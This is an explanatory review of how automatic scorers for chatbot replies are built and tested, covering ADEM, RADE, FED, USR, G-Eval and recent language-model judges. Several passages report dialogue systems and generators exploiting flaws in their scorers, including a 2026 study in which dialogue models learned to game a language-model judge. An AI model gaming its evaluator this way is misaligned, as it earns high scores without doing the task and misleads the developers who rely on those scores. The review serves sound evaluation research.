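Tao and colleagues describe the blend's correlation as near-human because 0.46 is close to 0.49, the average correlation between two raters. But their plots set each automatic score against the average of the nine ratings, which is much less noisy than one person's rating. A fairer comparison would also set a single rater against an average. If every pair of raters has a correlation of ρ, one rater's correlation with the average of k others is

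ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.49 and k = 8, this is 0.66, well above the blend's 0.46. For the generative system, it is 0.64, compared with 0.45 for the blend.

Under the same assumption, a scorer that perfectly predicted the raters' shared opinion would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the average of nine ratings, so low agreement between raters doesn't limit a scorer to 0.49 either. Individual raters disagreed a lot, but their average was fairly stable, and RUBER was still far from matching it.

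#### Other conversations and other blends

The reference helped more when the trained context part was applied to unfamiliar text. On Baidu Tieba, the context part fell to 0.29 and the reference part scored 0.27. Combining them with the geometric mean gave 0.39 and with the arithmetic mean 0.36, but taking the maximum gave only 0.27. The two means improved on the context part by 0.10 and 0.07, about two to three times the gain on Douban, though the Tieba test was smaller.

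Combining two weak scores doesn't produce a strong one, however. On the six English sets in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, RUBER's correlation never exceeded 0.25, and BERT-RUBER's best was 0.34.

The study also averaged other scorers. Adding PONE, which uses the reference, to GRADE, which doesn't, raised GRADE's correlation from 0.20 to 0.28 on TopicalChat, from 0.36 to 0.44 on PersonaChat and from 0.12 to 0.19 on Twitter. The correlation fell slightly on the three sets that GRADE's developers collected. PONE also uses the context, so the gains may not come entirely from the reference.

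An average of all the scorers in the study matched or beat the best single scorer on four of the six sets. On the DailyDialog replies, however, the average reached only 0.16, while DEB alone reached 0.34. A plain average gives every scorer equal weight, so poor scorers can cancel out a good one.

### ADEM: learning the combination from ratings

ADEM sets the weights by fitting them to human ratings. Its score, (cᵀMp + rᵀNp − α)/β, adds a context term to a reference term, much like RUBER's arithmetic mean. Lowe and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next utterance in Twitter conversations, then used it to turn the context, reference and reply into vectors. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers, so M and N have 2,500 entries each. Training then minimizes

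Σ (score − human rating)² + a penalty on large entries

Both matrices start as the identity matrix, which makes the two terms plain dot products. These initial scores have almost no correlation with the human ratings, so ADEM's results come from training on those ratings.

The data had 1,026 Twitter contexts with four replies each. The replies came from two retrieval systems, a generator and people who wrote new ones for the study. Of the 4,104 ratings, 2,872 were used for training. In a separate experiment, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with 5% of the training data to 0.33 with 25%, 0.39 with half and 0.40 with all of it, so more ratings of the same kind would probably have added little.

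On the test set, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with human scores, far above BLEU-2's 0.12 and ROUGE's 0.15. People gave 237 of the 616 test replies at least 4 points. With all scores converted to the human scale, BLEU-2 and ROUGE both gave 146 of those 237 replies less than 2 points. ADEM gave 60 of those 146 more than 4.

A developer needs to score systems that didn't exist when the ratings were collected. To simulate this, Lowe and colleagues left one source of replies out of training and tested ADEM only on that source. Pearson's correlation was 0.20 for one retrieval system, 0.03 for the other, and 0.15 for both the generator and the human writers. Replies from one source vary less in quality, which lowers the correlation, but these results are still poor.

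#### What the formula cannot express

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, point out that for a fixed context and reference, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector:

score = aᵀp − b, where a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr)/β and b = α/β

A reply whose vector lies halfway between two others therefore gets the average of their scores. If an acceptance scores 5 and a refusal scores 4, a muddled reply halfway between them must score 4.5. On an open-ended turn, ADEM cannot give high scores to two different good replies and a low score to a reply between them.

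Another weakness of the sum is that it can't give the reference more weight for a factual question than for an invitation. The reference term doesn't involve the context, so resembling the reference earns the same number of points in every conversation, even though the context term can subtract points from the total.

#### Simple changes to the reply

Sai and colleagues then used ADEM to score good human replies from Twitter, which three people had rated 4 or higher on average, and altered versions of those replies. The last column shows how often the altered version outscored the original.

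| Reply | Average ADEM score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM scored the reversed reply higher than the original about half the time. Removing the punctuation changed its ranking of the replies more than jumbling their words did, with correlations to the original scores of 0.55 and 0.68 respectively. Repeating the context as the reply earned 3.03, more than the average good reply. The originals were the reference replies themselves, so ADEM failed to penalize the altered replies even though its input included the correct wording.

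The scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.34 around 2.75. Sai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication of vectors in the formula, which tends to bunch the vectors together. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that the scores avoided extremes, and attributed this to the squared error, which heavily penalizes extreme predictions that are wrong. A narrow range alone would do little harm, because correlation does not depend on scale, but the failure to separate sensible replies from scrambled ones is more serious.

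A system trained to maximize ADEM's score could exploit these faults. When Sai and colleagues searched a large collection of customer-service tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each context, the average ADEM score rose to 3.93, but people gave such replies an average of only 1.9. In one conversation where somebody is getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply wishing them well and 3.9 to one offering an autographed item for sale.

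In a review of the work, published on the website ML Retrospectives, ADEM's lead author agrees that it generalizes poorly. A student had tested it on 84 handwritten replies, and short relevant replies and short irrelevant ones both averaged 3.5. The lead author attributes the problem to the small dataset and to the poorly paid workers who wrote the human replies and kept them short. The lead author also reports a test that is not in the paper, in which ADEM's scores did not correlate with the human ratings that Liu and colleagues had collected, even on Twitter.

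### RADE: the reference as a benchmark

*RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the reference as an example of a reply of known quality. A new reply may differ from it completely and still score higher. To create the training data, annotators read a context, a reference that already had a score, and a chatbot's reply. They scored the chatbot's reply above, below or level with the reference, and could correct the reference's score if it seemed wrong.

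The model, which builds on the pretrained language model BART, takes the context, reference and reply as one sequence and predicts two scores, ŝ_h for the reference and ŝ_a for the reply. The input doesn't include the reference's human score, so the model has to evaluate the reference as well as the reply. Unlike ADEM's sum, this design lets the comparison with the reference depend on the context.

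Training adds up four losses. Two are the squared errors of the predicted scores. Another trains the model to write the reference from the context alone, which should teach it what kinds of reply are likely. The last applies when people rated the reply above the reference:

−log( e^ŝ_a / (e^ŝ_h + e^ŝ_a) )

If the model predicts 4 for the reference and 3 for a better reply, this loss is 1.31. If it predicts 3 for the reference and 4 for the reply, the loss falls to 0.31. The model therefore learns that a reply can score higher than its reference, which is impossible with a similarity score.

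Shi and colleagues trained RADE on 54,438 rated examples from earlier datasets, then on their own ratings of three kinds of conversation. The table shows Pearson's correlation on their test sets.

| Scorer | Chitchat | Empathetic dialogue | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| QuantiDCE, no reference, trained on the new ratings | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| BART with a simple scoring layer, trained on the new ratings | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
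| RADE before training on the new ratings | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| RADE | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| RADE without the ranking loss | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| RADE without the reply-writing loss | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

RADE clearly does best, but it is less certain why. The researchers removed two of the losses one at a time, and the correlation fell each time. They didn't remove the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes. QuantiDCE doesn't use a reference, but it also differs from RADE in design and training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the reference's effect.

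The annotators had also seen the reference and its score before they rated the reply. Their ratings probably depend partly on how good the reference looked, and only a scorer with access to the reference can predict that part. This favours RADE over reference-free scorers. The training and test replies also came from the same chatbots, and the same overlap had made ADEM look better than it was.

Ratings from other research groups are a stricter test. RADE without the final training stage reached 0.48 on TopicalChat, where the best earlier scorer had 0.41. On the DailyDialog replies, it reached 0.36, compared with 0.34 for DEB. On PersonaChat, it reached 0.45, below the 0.50 of USL-H, which uses no reference. These results support RADE's approach, but its advantage is much smaller than on its own data.

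### What each approach costs

All three scorers normally need a reference for every context they score, which takes no extra work where a human reply is already on record. They differ more in the ratings they need for training.

| Scorer | Human ratings for training | Unrated conversations for training |
|---|---|---|
| RUBER | none | 1.4 million query-reply pairs |
| ADEM | 2,872 replies, one rating each | Twitter conversations |
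| RADE | 7,512 replies, at least three annotators each, plus 54,438 rated examples from earlier work | none beyond BART's own training |

Ghazarian and colleagues built on RUBER partly because it depends little on human ratings. Developers who retrain it still need some ratings to check the result, and to choose a rule for combining the two scores if they don't use one of the means.

RADE's annotators also had to judge several qualities of each reply, such as relevance and fluency, so it takes by far the most work of the three to reproduce. However, training it on 1,200 of the 3,022 examples for empathetic dialogue lowered its correlation only from 0.86 to 0.81. A more lasting problem is that ratings describe particular chatbots and topics. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* warns that a scorer trained on them may fit those chatbots and topics too closely, and ADEM's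 results on unfamiliar systems support this.

Shi and colleagues also tried substitutes for a missing reference on the FED dataset. RADE's correlation was 0.38 when the substitute was a reply retrieved from other conversations, and 0.34 when GPT-3 wrote it. QuantiDCE, which uses no reference, had 0.32. The reference evidently doesn't have to be a human answer to the same message. But the researchers didn't try an irrelevant reply as the reference, so it remains unclear how good the substitute has to be, or whether RADE used it at all.

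## Language models scoring a reply from the conversation alone

RADE needed substitute references on the FED dataset because nobody had written any for its conversations. A language model can score these replies without a reference. Its training text includes a vast number of conversations, so a developer may not have to train a separate scorer. But a language model produces text, so researchers have had to find ways to get a score from it.

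### Likely follow-ups

People sometimes respond to a dull remark with something like "That's really boring." Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, based a scorer on such responses. The scorer, which is also called FED, uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. It computes how likely DialoGPT is to follow a reply with each of several remarks that the researchers wrote by hand:

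score = Σᵢ log P(pᵢ | context, reply) − Σⱼ log P(nⱼ | context, reply)

Here the pᵢ are positive remarks, such as "Wow! Very interesting", and the nⱼ are negative ones. Suppose that after one reply, a positive remark has a log-probability of −9 and a negative remark has −12. The score is 3, which means the positive remark is e³ (about 20) times as likely as the negative one. If the values after another reply are −11 and −10, that reply scores −1.

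FED has separate remarks for eighteen qualities, eight of single replies and ten of whole conversations. With the larger DialoGPT model, its scores for single replies had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.41 for how interesting the reply is, 0.15 for its relevance and 0.21 for its overall quality. By comparison, one person's overall rating had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the other raters' ratings, after the researchers removed outliers.

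Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the uneven results to Reddit. Its users react to interesting posts but seldom say that a post was relevant or consistent, so the probability of such a remark carries little information. The researchers also warn that a system could score highly by writing replies that provoke the right follow-ups.

### Several quality models in one score

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) instead combines several models that each score a different quality. All of them start from RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. One hides each word of the reply in turn, computes the probability of that word from the words around it, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. This mainly measures whether the wording is natural.

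Two other models learn by negative sampling to tell real replies from random ones. One uses the conversation and a fact that the reply should draw on, and the other uses only the fact. Like other scorers trained this way, they should score generic replies lower than replies specific to the context.

A regression then combines the estimates of five qualities into one score. The researchers fitted its weights to human ratings, so USR depends on some ratings, although the models that estimate the qualities do not. When they gave the regression people's own ratings of the five qualities, its output had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the overall ratings. With the models' estimates instead, the correlation was 0.42 on TopicalChat and 0.47 on PersonaChat. Most of the error therefore comes from estimating the qualities rather than from combining them.

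METEOR, the best reference-based measure in the same test, did worse on both collections. On PersonaChat, the model that used both the conversation and the fact reached 0.48 by itself, so combining the models did not improve the result there.

### Asking for a score

Once language models could follow instructions, researchers could ask them for a score. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a quality in the prompt, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and has the model write out steps for judging it. *G-EVAL* then adds those steps, the conversation and the reply to the prompt, and the model gives a score.

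They found that one number often dominates, and that models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many replies therefore tie. G-Eval breaks the ties by weighting each possible score s by its probability:

score = Σ s · p(s)

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each text and used their frequencies instead. Here are invented frequencies for two replies to an invitation to see a film.

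| Reply | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure." | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3.85 |
| "Sure, what's on?" | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4.30 |

For the second reply, the calculation is 0.05 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.30. The most frequent score is 4 for both replies, so a judge that gave only that score would rate them equal. Their averages differ, though with 20 samples the average has a standard error of about 0.13.

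The researchers tested G-Eval on TopicalChat replies that Mehri and Eskenazi's raters had scored. The table gives Spearman's correlation for four qualities.

| Scorer | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Use of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| USR | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

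The evidence for the weighting comes from scoring summaries. Removing the weighting lowered the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.35 with GPT-3.5, but only from 0.51 to 0.50 with GPT-4.

### How closely the judges follow human ratings

An early survey, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023), tested 30 language models on twelve sets of replies and conversations, and compared the best with GPT-4. Training to follow instructions made a large difference. LLaMA-7B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.02 with people's overall ratings of single replies, while those of Alpaca-7B, the same model with instruction training, reached 0.39. The correlation was 0.54 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.68 for GPT-4.

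GPT-4 judged relevance (0.70) much better than specificity (0.34). For all six models that the researchers checked, the average of the scores for separate qualities followed the overall ratings at least slightly better than a single overall score did. For single replies, the gain was largest for WizardLM, one of the small models, which rose from 0.31 to 0.41. The gain for PaLM 2 was tiny.

The researchers also spoiled good replies and counted how often the score fell by more than a set margin. When they introduced a contradiction, PaLM 2's score fell by more than that margin in 53% of cases, and ChatGPT's in only 10%. Yet ChatGPT's average correlation across the five qualities was slightly higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.45 for PaLM 2.

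Judges have improved greatly since then, but results published in 2026 still range from excellent to useless. The studies differ in their tasks, scales and prompts, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

The best results come from *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests speech models in conversations with several people. Scores from the judge Gemma-4-31B had Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 with human ratings of 100 samples on three groups of qualities. Scores from a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had correlations of 0.73 to 0.77 on the same samples. The samples came from five systems, and differences between those systems may have made the samples easier to rank.

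*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a language model judge's ratings with people's on 360 dialogues between coding agents and simulated users. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

*StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy sessions, reports the worst results. Language models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.33 for the depth of a session and 0.36 for its progress, but below 0.10 in absolute value for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. The human raters agreed well on adherence (kappa 0.79), so noisy ratings cannot explain the low correlation there. A developer therefore has to check a model's scores against human ratings for the specific quality and kind of conversation being evaluated.

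### Live conversation

In a recorded conversation, each reference reply responds to the line before it. Suppose the recorded speaker declines an invitation to the cinema and the two friends plan a run instead. If a chatbot accepts the invitation, its partner may ask which film it would like to see. The next recorded reply, perhaps "I'll bring my running shoes," does not answer that question.

Writing more references in advance soon becomes impractical. If each of five turns allowed only three replies with different meanings, the conversation could take 3⁵ = 243 courses. People can write references afterwards, but only for the course the conversation took, and the next version of the chatbot will probably take a different one. A language model can write a reference during the conversation, but if it works from the conversation alone, the reference contains no information that the model could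 not have used to score the reply directly. A scorer for live conversations therefore has to be reference-free.

Live conversations also show why scoring single replies is not enough. In Mehri and Eskenazi's FED data, people rated single replies from the chatbot Meena higher on average than those from human speakers (4.19 versus 3.85 out of 5), but they rated Meena's whole conversations lower (4.11 versus 4.60). The human conversations scored higher for depth and diversity, for example, neither of which is visible in a single reply.

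#### Judging whole conversations in 2026

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. The speakers had answered survey questions about how well their conversation went. Four models with at most about 30 billion parameters scored each conversation from 0 to 10, using the audio or a transcript. The best Spearman correlation between a model's scores and the speakers' answers was 0.32.

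The judges could tell very good conversations from very bad ones. When the researchers paired the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful, the best judge ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. But always choosing the longer conversation was right for 83% of them. On more typical pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time and the length rule 61%.

The researchers then collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed a flight, some with AI systems and some with a human agent. Other people compared pairs of calls by how well the agent did the task and how human it sounded.

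| Method | Better at the task | More human |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65% | 60% |
| Best judge in each column | 65% | 67% |
| People | 84% | 87% |

Length was informative in both settings, but in opposite directions. Strangers who enjoy a conversation tend to keep talking, whereas a long call about a flight probably means something went wrong. A judge that generally scores long conversations higher would therefore do well on the first set and badly on the second.

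Different judges also use different parts of the scale. To correct this, Züfle and colleagues run every new judge on the same 32 conversations and match its mean and standard deviation to the human ones:

calibrated score = μ_human + (σ_human / σ_judge) · (score − μ_judge)

The human scores for these conversations average 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge's scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a score of 7.5 becomes 0.785 + 0.094 = 0.879.

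The formula also worked on the flight calls, which the researchers had not used to fit it. The average distance between two judges' distributions of overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But the formula never changes the order in which a judge ranks conversations, so it cannot make a judge better at telling good calls from bad ones. Two judges could have identical distributions after calibration and still rank the calls in opposite orders.

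### Bunched and unstable scores

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues examined how consistently judges score a single response. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and had twelve judges score every response ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. Scores vary because the judge's output is sampled randomly. Always taking the most probable output removes this variation, but a judge can then repeat the same mistake every time.

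The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Better responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and some judges gave the worse ones between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50% of pairs, equal in 43% and lower in 7%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the shares were 61%, 27% and 12%. The finer scale broke many of the ties, and about 70% of the broken ties favored the better response. The better response here was the one GPT-4 preferred, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

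Scores bunch together in dialogue too. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese conversations meant to comfort patients, the language model gave every conversation a perfect score on some qualities. Because those scores did not vary, the researchers could not compute their correlation with human ratings.

Girrbach and colleagues propose to replace the written score with a number computed inside the model. They tried three such numbers:

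- the probability-weighted average that G-Eval uses
- the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good
- the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell better responses from worse ones

The table shows how often each method preferred the better response, averaged over ten test sets. The researchers broke ties between written scores at random. They trained probes for only three of these models.

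| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The weighted average worked best for the three strongest judges, but it made Qwen3 14B worse. It failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, because Prometheus did not follow the new prompt. Probes worked with every model tested, but they need training data and access to the model's activations, which the makers of many commercial models do not provide.

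For the three strongest judges, the weighted average hardly changed the correlation with ratings of single responses. With Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was 0.60 for the weighted average and 0.61 for the written score. The main benefit is therefore breaking ties between responses. These tests used general requests to an assistant, so they do not show how much the methods would help in casual conversation.

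### Defective replies that score well

A high correlation with ratings of ordinary replies does not guarantee that a judge will notice an odd one. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested this with four kinds of defective reply:

- the real reply with a speaker label in front, such as "teacher:"
- a fixed phrase, such as "I don't know, what do you think?"
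- the real reply with its grammar damaged, for example by jumbling the words
- a repetition of the last line of the conversation, sometimes followed by the real reply

The study compared UniEval, a model of about 800 million parameters that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, with several prompted language models. It tested the prompted models using both the written score and the probability-weighted average score. The table shows each scorer's Kendall correlation with overall human ratings on DailyDialog and the percentage of cases in which it failed to rate the real reply above the defective one.

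| Scorer | Correlation | Label | Fixed phrase | Grammar | Repetition | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 76 | 23 |
| Mixtral, written | 0.51 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 43 | 23 |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.49 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 35 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, written | 0.51 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 39 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, written | 0.56 | 27 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
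| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 had the same correlation with written scores, but Mixtral failed three times as often on speaker labels. Weighting GPT-4o's scores lowered its correlation from 0.56 to 0.53 but also reduced its average failure rate from 10% to 3%. Choosing between the two GPT-4o versions by correlation alone would therefore favor the less robust one.

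Ties probably explain much of this. If GPT-4o gives 5 to both the real reply and the version with a label, that counts as a failure. The weighted average can break the tie. Ties may also have inflated the results for the written scores in the other column. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that Kendall's correlation was higher for tied whole-number scores, and considered this misleading. The weighted version may therefore be no worse at ranking ordinary replies.

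Some defects are also more serious than others. Many people would barely mind a stray label or missing full stop, but a chatbot that repeats the user's question has failed to answer. UniEval gave such replies an equal or higher score 76% of the time on DailyDialog and 4% on TopicalChat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that TopicalChat's longer replies make repetition easier to recognize. UniEval's training data also included TopicalChat conversations, which may have helped.

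### One model judging another

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object to reference-free scores in principle. A system that generates text has some function θ(x, y) that rates an output y for an input x, and it searches for the output with the highest value:

ŷ = argmax_y θ(x, y)

A reference-free scorer M(x, y) takes the same inputs as θ, so a developer could replace θ with M and generate whatever scores best. No other system could score higher under M. Comparing systems by M therefore measures how close they come to the outputs M scores highest, even where M is wrong. A reference-based score also depends on a reference that the system does not have when it generates a reply, so the system cannot maximize that score directly.

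#### The evidence from translation and summaries

They tested this on two translation scorers and one summary scorer. For Prism-src, which scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, they generated the translations with the highest scores. One German sentence says that a man has a bad hangover, but the word for hangover can also mean tomcat. The generated translation, "He has only one powerful cat", scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6.

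For COMET-QE, a scorer trained on human ratings, they generated several translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest score. Their German-to-English translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best existing system. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the sentence from the article that raised the score most. Each of the three methods beat every existing system on the score it optimized. But their outputs were often average or worse on reference-based measures, and nobody collected human ratings of them.

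In a further test, Deutsch and colleagues treated the output each scorer rated highest as a reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. On average, these similarities correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores of the systems and at 0.92 with COMET-QE's. They conclude that scoring without a reference is roughly the same as comparing an output with a hidden reference produced by the scorer.

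This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. If the translation the scorer rates highest is reasonably good, better systems will produce output closer to it, and a high correlation will appear even without any unfair preference. Showing harm would require evidence that the scorer ranks systems with output similar to that translation higher than people do. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that Agrawal and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in Prism-src and did not find it.

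#### How far the argument applies to dialogue

A developer can optimize a chatbot's replies for a dialogue scorer, for example by having the chatbot write ten replies and send the one that scores highest. If the developer then evaluates the chatbot with the same scorer, the chatbot's score will be too high, because the selection also favours replies that the scorer overrates. The size of this error depends on how often the scorer is wrong, and a perfect scorer would pick the best reply.

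There is also some evidence that model judges favour text like their own. In the G-Eval study, GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher scores than summaries by people, even where human judges preferred the human-written ones. The human judges agreed poorly with one another, though, and the researchers call the result preliminary. Mehri and Eskenazi had already warned that USR might misjudge replies from a model too similar to its own. The risk is greatest when the judge and the chatbot have learned the same falsehood, because the judge then has no basis for marking down the chatbot's mistake.

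The idea of a hidden reference fits open conversation less well than translation. A translation has to keep the meaning of its source, so one favourite translation can represent most good ones. But a dialogue scorer can give high scores to both an acceptance and a refusal of the same invitation, which it could not do by measuring similarity to one favourite reply.

Deutsch and colleagues also treat it as a fault when a scorer ranks systems above human writers. The human texts in their data were very likely better, but this is less certain in dialogue, where people rated Meena's single replies above human ones. When Mehri and Eskenazi tested USR, they had people write new replies to the recorded contexts. Raters gave these 4.8 out of 5 on both collections, against 4.3 and 4.4 for the original replies, so a scorer that always ranked the original reply first would often be wrong.

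Reference-based scores can be exploited too. Mehri and Eskenazi answered every TopicalChat context with the same string of the ten most common tokens, which begins ". i the , that a". It scored 25.6 on F-1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference), 3.6 points more than a trained dialogue model. Deutsch and colleagues themselves mention a translation method that generates many candidates, treats each as a possible reference, and picks the one that scores best on average against the others. That average only approximates the score against the real reference, so having a reference makes exploitation harder but not impossible.

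Giving the judge a reference answer may not prevent a dialogue model from exploiting the score during training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) shows that dialogue models learned to exploit an LLM judge. That judge probably saw the real reply, because the criteria on which the study checked its judges included semantic similarity, which requires a second text for comparison.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting human references and using reference-free scores only to diagnose a system's behaviour, not to measure progress. Live conversations have no such references, but developers can still reduce the risk of a system exploiting flaws in its scorer. They can use one model to choose or train replies and an unrelated one to evaluate them, and they can have people rate a sample of the highest-scoring replies, where exploitation is most likely to show.

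## Which errors each input lets a scorer detect

A scorer must give equal scores to cases with equal inputs. If people would rate two such cases differently, the scorer is wrong about at least one of them, however much data it has learned from. When the right scores are a and b and the scorer gives s to both,

|s − a| + |s − b| ≥ |a − b|

If one case deserves 5 points and the other 1, a judge that gives both the same score will be off by at least 2 points on average. A judge with randomly sampled output may score the two cases differently, but only by chance.

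### The limits set by the inputs

A reply that suggests doing something active suits an invitation to see a movie, but not a request for film tips. If the reference is the same in both cases, a scorer that does not use the context has to give the reply the same score.

Similarity measures also discard information they receive. They reduce the reply and the reference to a single number, so a good reply scores the same as a bad one if both differ equally from the reference. For example, "Sure, what's on?" and "My brother plays the drums" both have a BLEU score of zero when the reference is the recorded refusal to see a movie. A better scorer could tell these replies apart even without the context, because the first sounds like an answer to an invitation.

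Without a reference, a scorer cannot tell which answer to "When does the film start?" is true, because the time differs from film to film. A director's birthplace, however, is the same in every conversation, and a language model may have learned it. If a model used as a scorer accepts a false birthplace, it either has not learned the right one or fails to use it, but it could in principle catch the error without a reference.

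A reference supplies a missing fact only if it states that fact. "No idea, I'll look it up" is a good reply to the question about the film, but a scorer can't use it as a reference to check the reply "At nine." The scorer could check that reply against the cinema's programme, so source material, meaning the facts or documents a reply should respect, can be more useful than a reference.

Missing inputs also limit how closely a scorer can follow human ratings. Its best possible score for any set of inputs is the average rating of all the cases that share them, and its Pearson correlation with the ratings cannot exceed

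r_max = √(variance of those averages / variance of the ratings)

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of three replies to the question about the film: the true time, rated 5, a false time, rated 1, and "I take a size nine," also rated 1. The film starts at eight in half of the conversations and at nine in the other half, and the false time is always the other one. A scorer that sees only the question and the reply can do no better than give 3 to either time and 1 to the shoe size. Its scores have a variance of 8/9 and the ratings have a variance of 32/9, so r_max is √(1/4) = 0.5. If shoe sizes replaced all the false times, the same scorer could reach 1. Without any shoe sizes, it would give every reply a 3, and its scores would not separate true times from false ones. The ranking of scorers therefore depends partly on the mix of errors in the test.

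### False answers to factual questions

Two widely used test sets contained few of the errors that a scorer needs a reference to detect. In *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) classified 120 contexts from TopicalChat and PersonaChat and found that all were open-ended. On these sets, ChatGPT without a reference reached average Pearson correlations of 0.55 and 0.45 with human ratings, while the best reference-based measures reached 0.32 and 0.20. The researchers then built two sets with closed-ended turns.

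KdConv-ADV comes from a Chinese collection of conversations that draw on a knowledge base. It has 91 closed-ended turns, which ask for things like a place or a date, and 91 open-ended ones, such as "What do you think of Tokyo?" GPT-4 wrote five replies to each. The researchers changed the key information in the replies to closed-ended turns to make them false, and corrected any errors in the replies to open-ended turns. For each turn, they kept the three replies with the lowest BLEU scores against the recorded reply.

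DSTC7-ADV has 342 closed-ended questions in English about what happens in a video. Each has six human answers with much the same meaning, one of which serves as the reference. The researchers reversed the meaning of the answers with small edits, such as changing "is" to "is not" or "one person" to "two persons".

BLEU-1 barely separated good replies from bad ones in either set. It averaged 0.16 for the good replies and 0.14 for the false ones on KdConv-ADV, and 0.32 for the true answers and 0.28 for the reversed ones on DSTC7-ADV.

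#### Where Hayao Miyazaki comes from

In one KdConv-ADV conversation, the speakers agree that the film director Hayao Miyazaki is a famous Japanese person, and one asks where in Japan he is from. ChatGPT scored four answers from 0 to 1 for consistency with the conversation and the facts.

| Answer, in translation | True? | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, followed by a question about his birthday (the reference) | yes | 0.9 |
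| Taipei, Taiwan | no | 1.0 |
| Yamaguchi Prefecture, in "Chang'an Kyushu" | no | 1.0 |
| Matsuyama City, Ehime Prefecture, Tokyo | no | 1.0 |

All three false answers scored higher than the true one. The prompt described each level of the scale, with 0.4 to 0.5 for a reply that fits the conversation but may deviate from established facts.

ChatGPT did not need to know Miyazaki's birthplace to reject these answers, because Taipei is not in Japan, Yamaguchi Prefecture is not on Kyushu, and Ehime Prefecture is not in Tokyo. In a harder example from the paper, ChatGPT gave scores of 0.9 to Munich and 0.85 to Stuttgart as the home city of the director Wim Wenders, who comes from Düsseldorf. Both are German cities, so a judge has to know the right answer to reject them.

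#### What the correlations measure

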